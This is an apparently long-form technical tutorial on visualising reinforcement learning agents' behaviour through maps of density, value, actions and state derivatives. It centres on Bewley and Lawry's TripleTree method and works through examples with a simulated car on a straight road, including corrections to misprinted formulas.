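# Maps of a Learned Agent's Behaviour: Density, Value, Action and Derivatives

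## Learned agents and the quantities that can be mapped

In *TripleTree*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) mapped the behaviour of a high-scoring agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They describe the simulated environment as symmetric, but their maps showed the agent collecting more reward when it approached from the left than from the right.

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. Reinforcement learning produces such programs by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards actions that earn more, without ever being shown the correct one. What it has learned is usually stored in a neural network, whose numbers no one can read as a set of rules, so people who want to understand the agent often have little to go on beyond its score. That score can mislead. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*,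 points out that the reward may leave out real downsides of deploying the agent because they are hard or impossible to express mathematically. For a closer look, an analyst can record many runs of the agent and draw maps showing what it did in the situations it met and what resulted.

### A car on a straight road

Bewley and Lawry test their method on a toy problem that illustrates all the basic ideas. A car drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. Its *state* consists of two numbers: its position, from 0 at the left wall to 3 at the right, and its speed, from −0.1 to 0.1, negative when it is moving left. The state includes speed because whether a car at position 2.5 can stop before the wall depends on how fast it is moving.

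At each step the car takes one of two *actions*: it adds 0.001 to its speed or subtracts 0.001. The environment (the road, the walls and the rule of motion) then supplies a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The car receives a reward in proportion to how fast it is going, in either direction. If it hits a wall, it receives another reward and the run ends. A run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*, which here lasts at most 100 steps.

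A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or give each action a probability. The best policy depends on the rewards, and Bewley and Lawry try four reward settings. In one, speed is rewarded and each wall carries a penalty of 100, and the best policy swings the car back and forth around the middle of the road. In another, each wall gives a reward of 10 and speed carries a small penalty.

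A hypothetical bad driver has a policy of accelerating to the right whenever its speed is below 0.05 and braking otherwise, regardless of its position. Each step gives a reward equal to the speed, and hitting either wall gives a penalty of 100. If the driver starts in the middle of the road, at position 1.5 and speed 0.05, it receives a reward of about 0.05 per step for 30 steps and then hits the right wall.

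The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards discounted:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 all future rewards count equally. Bewley and Lawry use 0.99, which reduces the penalty for a crash from 100 to about 74 when the crash is 30 steps away. The speed rewards add up to about 1.3 after discounting, so the bad driver's return is roughly −73. Bekkemoen lists several reasons for discounting. One is that more distant rewards are less certain. Another is convenience, because an endless sum of rewards stays finite when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.99, the sum can never exceed a hundred times the largest single reward.

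*Value* is the expected return from a state when the agent follows its policy. Nothing on this road is random, so one run from a state gives its exact value. In most environments, the same state can lead to different outcomes, and value is the average return over them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a state can give little reward now and still have high value, because good states usually follow it. Our bad driver's states have low value even though it collects a positive reward at every step on its way to the wall.

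Value also depends on the policy as well as the state. A careful driver in the same state needs about 1.25 units of road to stop and has 1.5. If it brakes at once and stays clear of both walls afterwards, every reward it receives is zero or more, and so is its return. The same position and speed therefore have a value of about −73 for one driver and at least zero for the other. A region of low value on a map may be dangerous, or this agent may just handle it badly.

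*Actor-critic* agents produce their own estimates of value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes their two parts: an actor that selects actions, and a *critic* that estimates value and supplies the feedback from which the actor improves. That feedback is the difference between the critic's estimate for a state and the sum of the reward then received and the discounted estimate for the next state. The critic can be wrong, so a map of its estimates can differ from a map of the returns the agent went on to collect.

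The road car has no critic and, strictly speaking, did not learn its policy. The problem is small enough that Bewley and Lawry could divide the states into a 30-by-30 grid and compute the best policy from the known rules, a technique called dynamic programming. This makes little difference to mapping, because their method makes no assumption about where a policy came from. They mention evolution and hand design as other possible origins.

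### Four quantities to map

Each step of a run leaves a record of the state, the action and the reward. An analyst can use a long series of these records to calculate four quantities for any *region*, a box of similar states that the map treats as one unit.

| Quantity | How to calculate it for a region | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Count the recorded states and divide by the size of the region | Where the agent spends its time |
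| Value | Average the discounted sums of the rewards that followed | How well things go for the agent from there |
| Action | Take the average action, or the most common one | What the agent does there |
| State derivative | Average the change from each state to the next | Where its situation is heading |

For the bad driver, the density map would show high density around a speed of 0.05, where every run that lasts long enough ends up. The action map would have two bands, one for accelerating and one for braking, with a straight border between them at that speed. The arrows of the derivative map would point along the road toward the right-hand wall, and the value map would grow darker in the same direction.

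Bewley and Lawry argue that an action map is not enough, even though the policy determines everything the agent does. A model of the policy alone uses only the states and actions. It discards the rewards and the order of events, so it cannot show how well the agent performs or where it is going. In their road experiments, they found regions where value varied a good deal while the action and the state derivative hardly changed. An action map would make such a region look uniform, even though an agent at one end might be about to crash while an agent at the other might have a long, high-reward drive ahead.

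### Three things called a derivative

The word "derivative" has three senses in this subject, and they are easy to confuse because all of them describe a change in something.

The *state derivative* is the change in the state from one step to the next, S(t+1) − S(t), with one number for each part of the state. For the bad driver at position 1.5 and speed 0.05, it is about +0.05 in position and −0.001 in speed. Both the agent and the environment contribute to it. A spacecraft falls whether or not its engine is firing, so a downward arrow doesn't prove that the agent chose to descend. On the road, the state derivative and the action are unusually closely related, because the action is the change in speed. Bewley and Lawry noticed that, as a result, regions chosen only to predict state derivatives also predicted actions very well.

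The *slope of value* measures how much the value would differ in a slightly different state, whether or not the agent moves there. If the bad driver starts 0.05 nearer to the right wall, its value drops from about −72.7 to about −73.5, a slope of roughly −16 per unit of road. Multiplying the slope of value by the state derivative gives approximately the change in value over one step, here −16 × 0.05, or −0.8. An agent that moves along a contour therefore keeps about the same value, even where the slope is steep.

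*Sensitivity* is how much the action changes when one part of the state changes slightly. The bad driver has no sensitivity to position at all, which is exactly what is wrong with it. To speed it responds only at 0.05, where the action flips. That is typical of agents with a few separate actions: sensitivity is zero almost everywhere, and the useful thing to know is where the flips lie. An engine with a continuous throttle gives a proper slope. In the simplest case the policy is linear,

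action = w₁ × position + w₂ × speed + b,

and then the coefficients w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) makes use of this form, replacing one complicated policy with several linear ones that each cover their own region of states.

The Shapley value, a popular measure related to sensitivity, comes from game theory and divides the credit for an output among the inputs. *ReShap* (2026) applies it to agents that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The paper samples states from 1,000 episodes for each of three learning algorithms and averages the size of each of 16 features' contributions to the chosen action. Shapley values are different from derivatives. For example, in a linear policy with independent inputs, a feature at its average value gets no credit however large its coefficient, even though a small change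 to the feature would change the action.

### The agent as a black box

All four quantities in the table are calculated from a log of states, actions and rewards, recorded in order with the start and end of each episode marked. The analyst treats the agent as a *black box*, meaning that they have no access to the inner workings of the agent or the environment. This approach is useful when a system's owner won't give access to its internals, and in the more common case where anyone can inspect the internals but nobody can interpret them.

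Bewley and Lawry assume that every number in the state has a plain meaning, such as a height or an angle, and they admit that this skips a difficult stage. If an agent sees only the pixels of a screen, somebody must first construct such variables to serve as the map's axes. A log also contains less independent data than its number of steps suggests. Gammelli and colleagues point out that successive steps are highly correlated, since each action influences the states that come after it. The road experiments used 10,000 recorded steps for each policy, but in runs of up to 100 steps those may amount to little more than a hundred separate drives.

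A log contains nothing about states the agent never entered. It also cannot always separate the influences on an action. If a car passes position 2 only at high speed, and brakes there, the log fits a driver that reacts to position just as well as one that reacts to speed. To tell them apart, the analyst has to choose states and either put the agent into them or feed them to its policy, then see which action results. This requires more than a log, but it doesn't require looking inside the agent.

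Watching an agent's behaviour cannot reveal the process behind it. Bewley and Lawry concede that this kind of analysis is "inherently limited", citing Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain human language in terms of outward behaviour. Sokoban is an example. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A certain type of agent plays it very well without an explicit model of the game, and plays better still with extra time to compute. This looks like planning, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the behaviour did not settle whether the agent plans, because other mechanisms might produce the same play.

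Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would later push a box off each square. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. They also found that they could steer the agent into carrying out different plans by altering its internal ones. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) extends this work by reading the plans directly from the network's channels, without probes. A log of moves contains none of this evidence, and two agents with identical logs could differ in whether they form such plans.

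The limit is less serious for the lander, at least at first, because records of behaviour are the right evidence for whether it does better from the left. They may not be enough to explain why.

### Where the approach comes from

In the 1990s, researchers were already using decision trees, which split data by a series of yes-or-no tests, to divide up an agent's states. Later work used trees to imitate an existing agent's value function or to model changes of state, and one 2010 paper mixed action and value. Bewley and Lawry were the first, as far as they knew, to put action, value and state derivative into a single tree. Each region of their tree carries all three predictions, so the maps for one agent share the same boundaries and a reader can compare them region by region.

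Such maps remain a small part of explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make these agents understandable. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in July 2025 and covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières (2026) sorts the methods that explain a whole policy into four groups: interpretable policies (88 works), readable models of the environment (49), summaries of behaviour (29) and visual analysis (10). Of the ten visual analysis works, five are interactive toolkits, three picture the internal representations of game-playing networks, and two plot measurements of behaviour. The count of ten somewhat understates the work on such maps, because Saulières places *TripleTree* under the clustering of states, among the environment models.

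In his doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), Bewley extended the trees to show how an agent changes while it learns, and also used them as reward functions for training new agents. His list of future work included thorough evaluations with users in real-world domains.

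## Recording an agent and dividing its states into regions

To map a trained agent, an analyst records it in action, divides the states it visited into regions, and calculates quantities for each region. How the analyst does this affects the map. For instance, starting the agent from random points spreads the recorded density over states that it would rarely reach by itself.

### Which version of the agent to record

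An agent changes throughout its training, so the analyst needs to pick one saved version, called a checkpoint. Training software often reports a running average of recent returns. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a paper on testing game-playing agents, points out that this average mixes several versions of the policy, so it does not describe any single version.

When a policy gives each action a probability, the recording software can draw actions according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. If an agent gives "left" a probability of 51% and "right" 49% in every state, random draws produce a log with an almost even mixture, while always taking the most probable action produces a log with only "left". Random draws show the policy that training produced. Always taking the most probable action creates a new policy from it, and the two agree only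 when one action is nearly certain. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* warns that test software can be labelled deterministic while drawing at random on every step, so the analyst should check the code. Recordings can also lack any variety in actions, as in *ReShap*, where one of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action at every recorded step and its Shapley values were negligible.

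The sensible default is to record the agent in the mode people will use. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes "switching off the noise" after training as common practice, but this doesn't work for some agents. The policy in *Refinement-Based Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) turns random noise into actions, and setting the noise to zero doesn't make it deterministic. When an agent is recorded with noise, its actions in a region may differ because the policy varies across the region or because of chance. Logging the action probabilities, where the agent provides them, separates the two causes.

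### Where to start the episodes

Episodes that begin where the agent normally begins show its ordinary behaviour, but they may cover very little of the state space and miss states where the agent fails. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four simulated walking robots, then made each agent take over partway through other agents' runs. On the humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from other PPO agents. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, the takeover failure rate was only 3.5%. Each humanoid agent had its own way of holding its upper body, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped.

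To reach unfamiliar states, the analyst can set the starting state at random, as Bewley and Lawry did in their road task. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two other methods, which are to interrupt the agent with a few random actions or to have it take over a run that another agent began. Some of the resulting states may be ones from which no agent could succeed. To avoid such states, Lan and colleagues used only the better half of the other agents' runs and checked that those agents could continue from the chosen states.

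The variety of situations recorded can matter more than the amount of data. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted decision trees to the behaviour of simulated cars on five road layouts. Trees fitted to the largest layout also predicted the cars' actions well on the others, but trees fitted to the smallest did poorly elsewhere, probably because the cars had met too few different arrangements of traffic.

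Recordings from ordinary starts and varied starts are best kept separate. The recording from ordinary starts is suitable for a density map, since density under varied starts partly reflects the analyst's choices. The recording from varied starts is better for finding out what the agent does, and how it fares, away from its usual path.

### What to log, and how episodes end

Besides the states, actions and rewards, the log should include an episode number and each episode's final state, which has no action after it. Without the final state, the analyst cannot calculate the last state derivative. The episode number helps the analyst avoid a worse error, subtracting states from different episodes, which would make the car seem to jump from the wall to the next starting point.

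An episode can end because something happened, such as a crash, or because time ran out. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a software library for sharing recordings of agents, stores the two cases as separate flags, called termination and truncation. The distinction is kept because treating a time limit as a real ending biases estimates of value.

On the road, the bias can be large. Suppose a car swings back and forth indefinitely and collects a reward of about 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true value is about 5. If the recording stops after 100 steps, the discounted sum of the recorded rewards is 3.2 from the first step, 2.0 from the halfway point and 0.05 from the last. The car may have the same position and speed each time, so the sums differ only because fewer steps remain in the recording. One remedy is to record for longer and compute no values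 for the last 300 steps of each truncated episode, since a reward 300 steps away has only 5% of its original weight. If the agent has a critic, the analyst can instead add the critic's discounted estimate for the final state, but any error in that estimate will affect the values.

Younis and colleagues also store each episode's random seed, the software versions and any *wrappers*, which are layers of code that alter the environment. Different versions of a physics simulator can produce different motion from the same policy. Wrappers can change what a map means. For example, the Atari wrappers in *ReShap* reduce every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so a value map made from those rewards would not show expected game points.

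### How many episodes to record

Bewley and Lawry recorded 100,000 steps for the lander, ten times as many as for each road policy. Because successive steps are closely related, the number of steps is a poor guide to how much evidence a recording contains. If a car spends 40 steps in a region during a single drive, the log gains 40 records but only one drive's worth of evidence about what happens to cars there.

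It is safer to count the episodes that passed through each region. If the returns from a region have a standard deviation of 50 across episodes, 25 episodes give the average return a standard error of about 10, and 100 episodes reduce it to about 5. Rarely visited regions need the most recording, since most new episodes will miss them.

Dependence between records also affects how the analyst tests a map. The usual test is to hold back some records and see how well the regions predict them. If the analyst picks those records at random, nearly every one will have a close neighbour from the same episode among the records used to build the map, and the predictions will look more accurate than they are. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot data, recommends keeping related records together when splitting a dataset, which for an agent's log means holding back whole episodes.

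### Grids, smoothing and trees

The simplest way to divide the states is with a *fixed grid*, which cuts the range of each variable into equal parts. A grid needs no fitting, and its cells are the same for every agent, so maps of two agents are easy to compare. If the grid is centred on zero, each cell also has an exact mirror image, which is useful for comparing left with right.

Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. Cutting each of the road's two variables into 30 parts gives 900 cells, with about 11 records per cell. The lander's state has eight numbers, two of which are yes-or-no flags. Cutting each of the other six into 30 parts gives about 2.9 billion cells, and 100,000 records could fill at most one cell in 29,000.

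*Kernel smoothing* does without cells. To estimate the value at a state s, it averages all the recorded returns and gives nearby records more weight:

estimated value at s = Σ K(s, Sₜ)Vₜ / Σ K(s, Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state at step t and Vₜ is the return from it. The weight K shrinks with distance at a rate the analyst sets. The map is smooth and has no artificial borders, but it also blurs real ones, including the line where the bad driver switches from accelerating to braking. The analyst must also decide what difference in speed counts as the same distance as one unit of position.

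With many variables, even the records nearest to a state can differ greatly from it. If records are evenly spread over two variables, a square that holds 1% of them covers a tenth of the range of each variable. With eight variables, a box that holds 1% of the records covers 56% of each range. A smoothed estimate then either averages over very different situations or relies on a few records.

A *decision tree* begins with all the records in one box and cuts it in two at a threshold on a single variable, such as "position below 1.75". It then cuts the resulting boxes in the same way, and the final boxes are called leaves. Because the algorithm chooses cuts to separate different behaviour, the tree can ignore irrelevant variables and use small boxes only where they are needed. The analyst controls the number of regions by deciding when to stop cutting, however many variables there are. Changing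 the units of the state doesn't change the possible cuts, because they depend only on the order of the records along each variable. Saulières counts 17 works that use decision trees as readable substitutes for a policy, more than use any other form.

The guide *Decision Trees*, from the Python library scikit-learn, warns that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. The algorithm that builds a tree is also *greedy*, meaning it makes the best immediate cut without checking whether another would allow better cuts later. Suppose an agent steers left when its tilt and spin have the same sign and right when they differ. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, a cut at zero tilt or zero spin alone doesn't separate the actions at all, but the two cuts together would separate them perfectly.

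More variables give a tree more opportunities to find patterns in noise, and each extra level doubles the number of records needed to fill it. As a starting point, scikit-learn suggests at least five records per leaf. For an agent's log, a minimum number of episodes per leaf would be safer, since five records can be consecutive steps from one episode. A tree's left and right regions may also have different sizes and borders, so a difference between them can reflect how the tree drew the regions as well as how the agent behaves.

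Regions can also have shapes other than boxes. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* forms regions by assigning each state to the nearest of several reference states. It adds reference states where the regions' simple policies perform badly and merges neighbouring regions whose policies are similar. The borders can run diagonally, but, as with smoothing, the result depends on how the analyst scales the variables. Boxes are easier to describe in words because a range for each variable defines them completely, such as "position between 1.1 and 1.32, speed between 0.021 and 0.045".

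### How TripleTree chooses its regions

TripleTree, Bewley and Lawry's method, adapts CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm. It first adds two figures to every record, the return Vₜ and the state derivative. It uses the return as an estimate of value. Returns are easiest to calculate backwards from the end of each episode, because each one equals the current reward plus γ times the next return.

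The algorithm then needs a measure of how mixed a group of records is. This is the group's *impurity*, and TripleTree uses three kinds.

For separate actions, it uses the *Gini impurity*. If a group has N records and nₐ of them contain action a, then

action impurity = Σₐ nₐ(N − nₐ) / N²

For discrete actions, TripleTree uses the Gini impurity, which is the probability that two records drawn at random, with replacement, contain different actions. It is 0 if all the actions are the same and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. For continuous actions, TripleTree uses the variance.

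Bewley and Lawry print this formula with 1 − nₐ where N − nₐ should be. For three records of each of two actions, the printed version gives −1/3 instead of 1/2. The corrected formula agrees with the standard one in scikit-learn and with the more general one in the 2020 paper on simulated cars. The misprint lowers the score of every cut of a group by the same amount, 1/N, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But TripleTree later divides the score by the impurity of the whole dataset, which the misprint makes negative, so the best cuts for predicting actions would count as the worst. Since Bewley and Lawry's trees did predict actions well, the error is probably only in the printed formula.

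*Value impurity* is the variance of the returns. *Derivative impurity* adds up the variances of the changes in each state variable, after scaling them so that variables with large changes don't dominate. Here the published formula has a second fault. It divides each variance by the standard deviation σ of that variable's changes over the whole dataset. A variance is in squared units, so the result still depends on the units: measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its contribution by 100. Dividing by σ² removes the units:

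derivative impurity = Σ (variance of the changes in the group / σ² for that variable)

With this correction, every variable that changes contributes exactly 1 to the impurity of the whole dataset.

The quality Q of a cut is the impurity before it minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their numbers of records. TripleTree calculates Q for action, value and derivatives, divides each by the corresponding impurity of the whole dataset, and combines them:

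combined score = θ₁Q(action)/I(action) + θ₂Q(value)/I(value) + θ₃Q(derivative)/I(derivative)

The three weights, written as θ (theta), determine how much each kind of prediction matters. With θ = [1, 0, 0], the tree models only the policy, and with [0, 1, 0] it models only the value. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice of cuts, so [1, 1, 1] produces the same tree as [1/3, 1/3, 1/3].

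### One cut worked by hand

This example uses six invented records of the bad driver, which accelerates when its speed is below 0.05 and otherwise brakes. Each record comes from a different episode, and the returns are round numbers.

| Record | Position | Speed | Action | Return | Change in position | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | accelerate | −50 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
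| 2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | brake | −60 | 0.08 | −0.001 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.03 | accelerate | −70 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.07 | brake | −80 | 0.07 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | accelerate | −90 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 0.06 | brake | −100 | 0.06 | −0.001 |

Before any cut, the action impurity is (3 × 3 + 3 × 3)/36 = 0.5. The returns have a mean of −75 and a variance of 291.7. The corrected derivative impurity is 2, or 1 for each variable.

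A cut at position 1.75 puts records 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Each side has two records of one action and one of the other, so its action impurity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/9 = 0.444. The action quality is 0.5 − 0.444 = 0.056, which is 11% of the original impurity. The cut does much better on value. The returns on each side have a variance of 66.7, so the value quality is 225, or 77% of the original variance. The derivative impurity falls only from 2 to 1.79, a reduction of 10%.

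Alternatively, cutting at a speed of 0.05 separates the two actions perfectly and removes 93% of the derivative impurity. It removes only 9% of the value impurity, because each side still contains cars at very different distances from the wall.

| Cut | Action | Value | Derivative | Score with equal weights | Score with θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1.75 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
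| Speed 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, the tree first cuts on speed, and with extra weight on value, it first cuts on position. In each case, none of the other eight possible cuts does better. Both trees would describe the same driver accurately, but a first cut on speed would draw a reader's attention to the rule the driver follows, while a first cut on position would draw it to the wall the driver is going to hit.

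In the same records, the standard deviation is about 0.022 for changes in position and 0.001 for changes in speed. Because of the scaling fault, position would contribute about 22 times as much as speed to the derivative impurity under the published formula. Recording position in units a hundred times smaller would raise this to about 2,200 times, with no change in the driver's behaviour.

### Growing the tree and linking its regions

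After each cut, TripleTree divides the leaf with the highest score, which is its impurity multiplied by its number of records. The three impurities are scaled and weighted as before. In the example with extra weight on value, the left half scores 1.65 and the right half 1.31, so TripleTree divides the left half next. It stops when the tree has a chosen number of leaves. CART works down one branch at a time, so it can reach that limit before dividing more mixed parts of the data.

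With this order, a noisy leaf can stay at the front of the queue even when cuts elsewhere would achieve more, because some impurity comes from chance or a time limit and no cut on the state variables can remove it. scikit-learn can also grow a tree best-first, but it largely avoids this problem by ranking leaves by how much a cut would reduce the impurity.

Each finished leaf carries its predictions of action, value and state derivative. TripleTree then uses the order of the records to calculate how the agent moves between leaves:

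probability of moving from leaf L to leaf M = visits to L that end with a move to M / all visits to L

A *visit* is an unbroken series of steps in the same leaf. If cars visit a leaf ten times, moving on to the next leaf seven times and crashing three times, the probability of moving on is 0.7 and the probability of crashing is 0.3, however long each visit lasted. TripleTree also stores the average length of the visits that end in each way. Visits cut short by a time limit need their own category, or they will look like crashes.

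Cars that enter a leaf at high speed may usually leave by one side and slower cars by another, but these probabilities record only the overall proportions. Linking one leaf to the next can therefore produce a route that no car could follow.

*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) chooses regions by comparing the movements of several agents, or of one agent at several stages of training. Its algorithm places cuts where the agents' movements between regions differ most, and a fixed penalty for each extra region keeps the number down. For an agent learning to cross a maze, it condensed 750 training episodes into 12 regions and 10 periods of learning. The method suits comparing agents but would be a poor choice for describing one agent, because its criterion doesn't favour cuts where all the agents move alike.

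Bewley and his colleagues still use greedy cuts in this method. In his thesis, Bewley lists better and more scalable ways of growing trees as future work.

### The road experiment

Bewley and Lawry used the road to find out how much accuracy a tree loses by making three kinds of prediction at once. They gave the car four different sets of rewards:

| Setting | Reward at left wall | Reward at right wall | Reward per unit of speed |
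|---|---|---|---|
| Left wall and speed rewarded | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both walls and speed rewarded | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both walls rewarded, speed penalized | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Both walls penalized, speed rewarded | −100 | −100 | 1 |

For each set, they recorded 10,000 steps of the best policy from random starting states. They then grew trees of up to 200 leaves with four weightings: action only, value only, derivatives only, and all three equally. They measured the proportion of wrong actions, the typical error in value, and the typical error in the derivatives relative to their standard deviations.

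Each single-purpose tree was the best at its own task, but the equal-weight trees came close. For actions and derivatives, they needed more leaves to reach a given accuracy. The difference in accuracy was largest at 50 to 100 leaves and had almost disappeared by 200. For value, a clear gap remained, and it was widest for the policy that avoids both walls. Bewley and Lawry attribute this gap to regions where only the value varies. Splitting such a region improves just one of the three predictions, so an equal-weight tree tends to split elsewhere.

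Trees grown only on derivatives also predicted actions very well, because on this road an action is a change in speed. There is less reason to expect the same result where an action's effect is delayed or mixed with other forces.

To choose a better compromise, Bewley and Lawry tried 21 evenly spaced weightings. For each one, they divided each of the three errors by the error of a single-leaf tree, which predicts the same thing everywhere. They then looked at the largest of the three ratios, since a versatile tree should not be bad at anything. For most weightings, the largest ratio was the one for value. The main exception was when derivatives had no weight, which made their ratio the largest. From heat maps of the results, they judged θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] to be close to the best compromise and used it for their maps of the road.

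The time limit may have contributed to the poor results for value. Bewley and Lawry do not mention correcting the returns of cars that were still driving after 100 steps. Without a correction, two cars in the same state would have different returns if one was nearer the end of its recording. Position and speed cannot predict that difference, so giving value more weight would not remove it.

The weighting is specific to this road and to the aim of avoiding a bad result on any of the three predictions. Someone who wants only a readable copy of the policy should put all the weight on actions. For the lander, Bewley and Lawry went back to equal weights.

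## Making and reading maps of visits and value

After dividing the states into regions, the analyst can make a density map just by counting the visits to each region, and a value map just by averaging the values within each region. Both maps are easy to misread. A region can look popular because the agent crosses it slowly, or look low-value because the recording stopped soon after the agent arrived.

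### Two ways to count visits

A density map starts from the share of its time that the agent spends in each region. In the plain version, every step counts equally:

share of time in a region = average over all steps t of P(Sₜ is in the region)

Here P is the probability when the agent follows its policy. A discounted version gives later steps less weight:

discounted visits to a region = Σ γᵗ P(Sₜ is in the region)

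To estimate the plain version from a log, the analyst counts the records in the region and divides by the total number of records. For the discounted version, the analyst sums γᵗ over the records in the region, where t is the step number counted from 0 in each episode, and divides by the number of episodes. Over an endless episode, the discounted visits to all regions add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

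Suppose a car spends the first 10 steps of a 100-step episode near its starting point and the other 90 in the middle of the road. The plain count puts 10% of its time near the start. Discounting raises that share to 15% with γ at 0.99 and to 65% with γ at 0.9. The plain count better shows where the agent spends its time, but the discounted count is more closely tied to value, because multiplying the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and summing gives the expected return from the start of an episode.

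### From counts to colours

Large regions collect more records than small ones, so the map has to correct for size:

density = (records in the region / all records) / scaled volume

A region's scaled volume is the product of the fractions of each variable's range that it spans. On the road, a region 0.3 wide in position and 0.02 wide in speed spans a tenth of each range, so its scaled volume is 0.01. If it holds 500 of 10,000 records, its density is 0.05/0.01 = 5, five times what it would be if the records were spread evenly.

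Bewley and Lawry divide the number of records in a region by its scaled volume without first dividing by the total number of records, which changes the figures but not the pattern. They take each variable's range from the recorded data, so one unusual record can affect the whole map. If a single car doubles the recorded range of speeds, the scaled volume of most regions halves and their density doubles, even though the other cars behaved as before. Maps of two agents should therefore use the same ranges.

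Bewley and Lawry recommend a logarithmic colour scale because density can vary by many orders of magnitude. On a linear scale that reaches 100, densities of 0.01 and 1 look identical. A logarithmic scale spaces all three values evenly. It also makes large differences look small, so the colour bar needs labels showing the actual densities. Empty cells need a separate colour because zero has no logarithm.

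A decision tree never produces an empty region, since every cut leaves some records on both sides. A huge leaf with five records in one corner is shown in an even, faint colour throughout, even in the parts the agent never entered, which a grid would show as empty.

Cell size is a compromise between noise and detail. The 30-by-30 road grid has about 11 records per cell. Even if the agent visited all cells equally and the records were independent, chance would typically shift a cell's count by about 3, so the map would look speckled. Larger cells reduce the speckle but dilute narrow paths. A path that fills a tenth of a cell appears at a tenth of its true density.

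TripleTree's leaves are a doubtful choice for mapping density, because the tree's cuts are not meant to separate busy areas from quiet ones. If a car brakes throughout a large area with similar results, the tree may leave that area whole, however unevenly the car visits it. It is safer to draw a grid or a smoothed map at two or three scales and trust only the features that appear in all of them.

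### Slow movement, starting points and short episodes

A density map counts steps, and a slow agent takes more steps to cross the same region. A car moving at 0.01 units per step needs 30 steps to cross 0.3 units of road, while a car moving at 0.1 needs three. One slow crossing leaves as many records as ten fast ones. On Bewley and Lawry's map of the lander, the ground is one of the densest areas because the agent slowly corrects its position there. The density alone cannot show how many landings needed corrections or how many corrections each one needed.

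Counting unbroken visits instead of steps separates the two cases. The number of records in a region is the number of visits times their average length, and the analyst can map each factor separately.

The starting states also affect the density map. If every episode starts near the left wall, that area will be dense even if the agent leaves at once and never returns. One check is to draw separate maps for early and late steps. If the dense area disappears after step 20, it came from the starting states.

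Late steps have their own bias, because only episodes that are still running contribute to them. Long episodes also dominate the whole map. If 50 episodes end in a crash after 10 steps and 50 continue for 100, the crashed episodes supply only 9% of the records, so the density map of an agent that often crashes can mostly show safe driving. Giving each episode the same total weight corrects this.

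### What density showed on the road

Bewley and Lawry's maps of the road task have position on one axis and speed on the other. For the two policies that earn a reward for speed and face no penalty at the walls, the density forms narrow arcs. For the policy that loses 100 points at either wall, the density forms a tight patch in the centre.

The arcs make physical sense, because a car with constant acceleration traces a parabola on these axes. The square of its speed changes in proportion to the distance it covers. But if cars started at random and all accelerated the same way, they would trace many parallel parabolas and fill the map. The arcs are narrow, which suggests that the policy brings cars from different starting states onto the same few paths.

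The central patch could come from a car that swings back and forth around the middle of the road or from one that drifts around there without a regular pattern, because a density map doesn't record the order of the steps. The arrows of a derivative map would distinguish the two.

### Comparing agents by where they go

Density can reveal differences between agents with similar scores. *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested this in several small games, including Keep-away. In Keep-away, one player tries to reach a landmark, and an opponent who doesn't know which landmark is the target tries to push that player away. The researchers trained a pair of players, recorded 200 episodes of their play, and used several algorithms to train imitators from the recordings.

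They then recorded the players' positions in 100 episodes for each algorithm. The starting state varied from one episode to the next, but every algorithm got the same set of starts, so differences between the maps could not come from the starting points. They smoothed the positions into density maps and measured how far each map was from that of the original players, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

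divergence = Σ p × log(p/q)

The sum runs over positions, and p and q are the two densities at each one. Identical maps have a divergence of 0.

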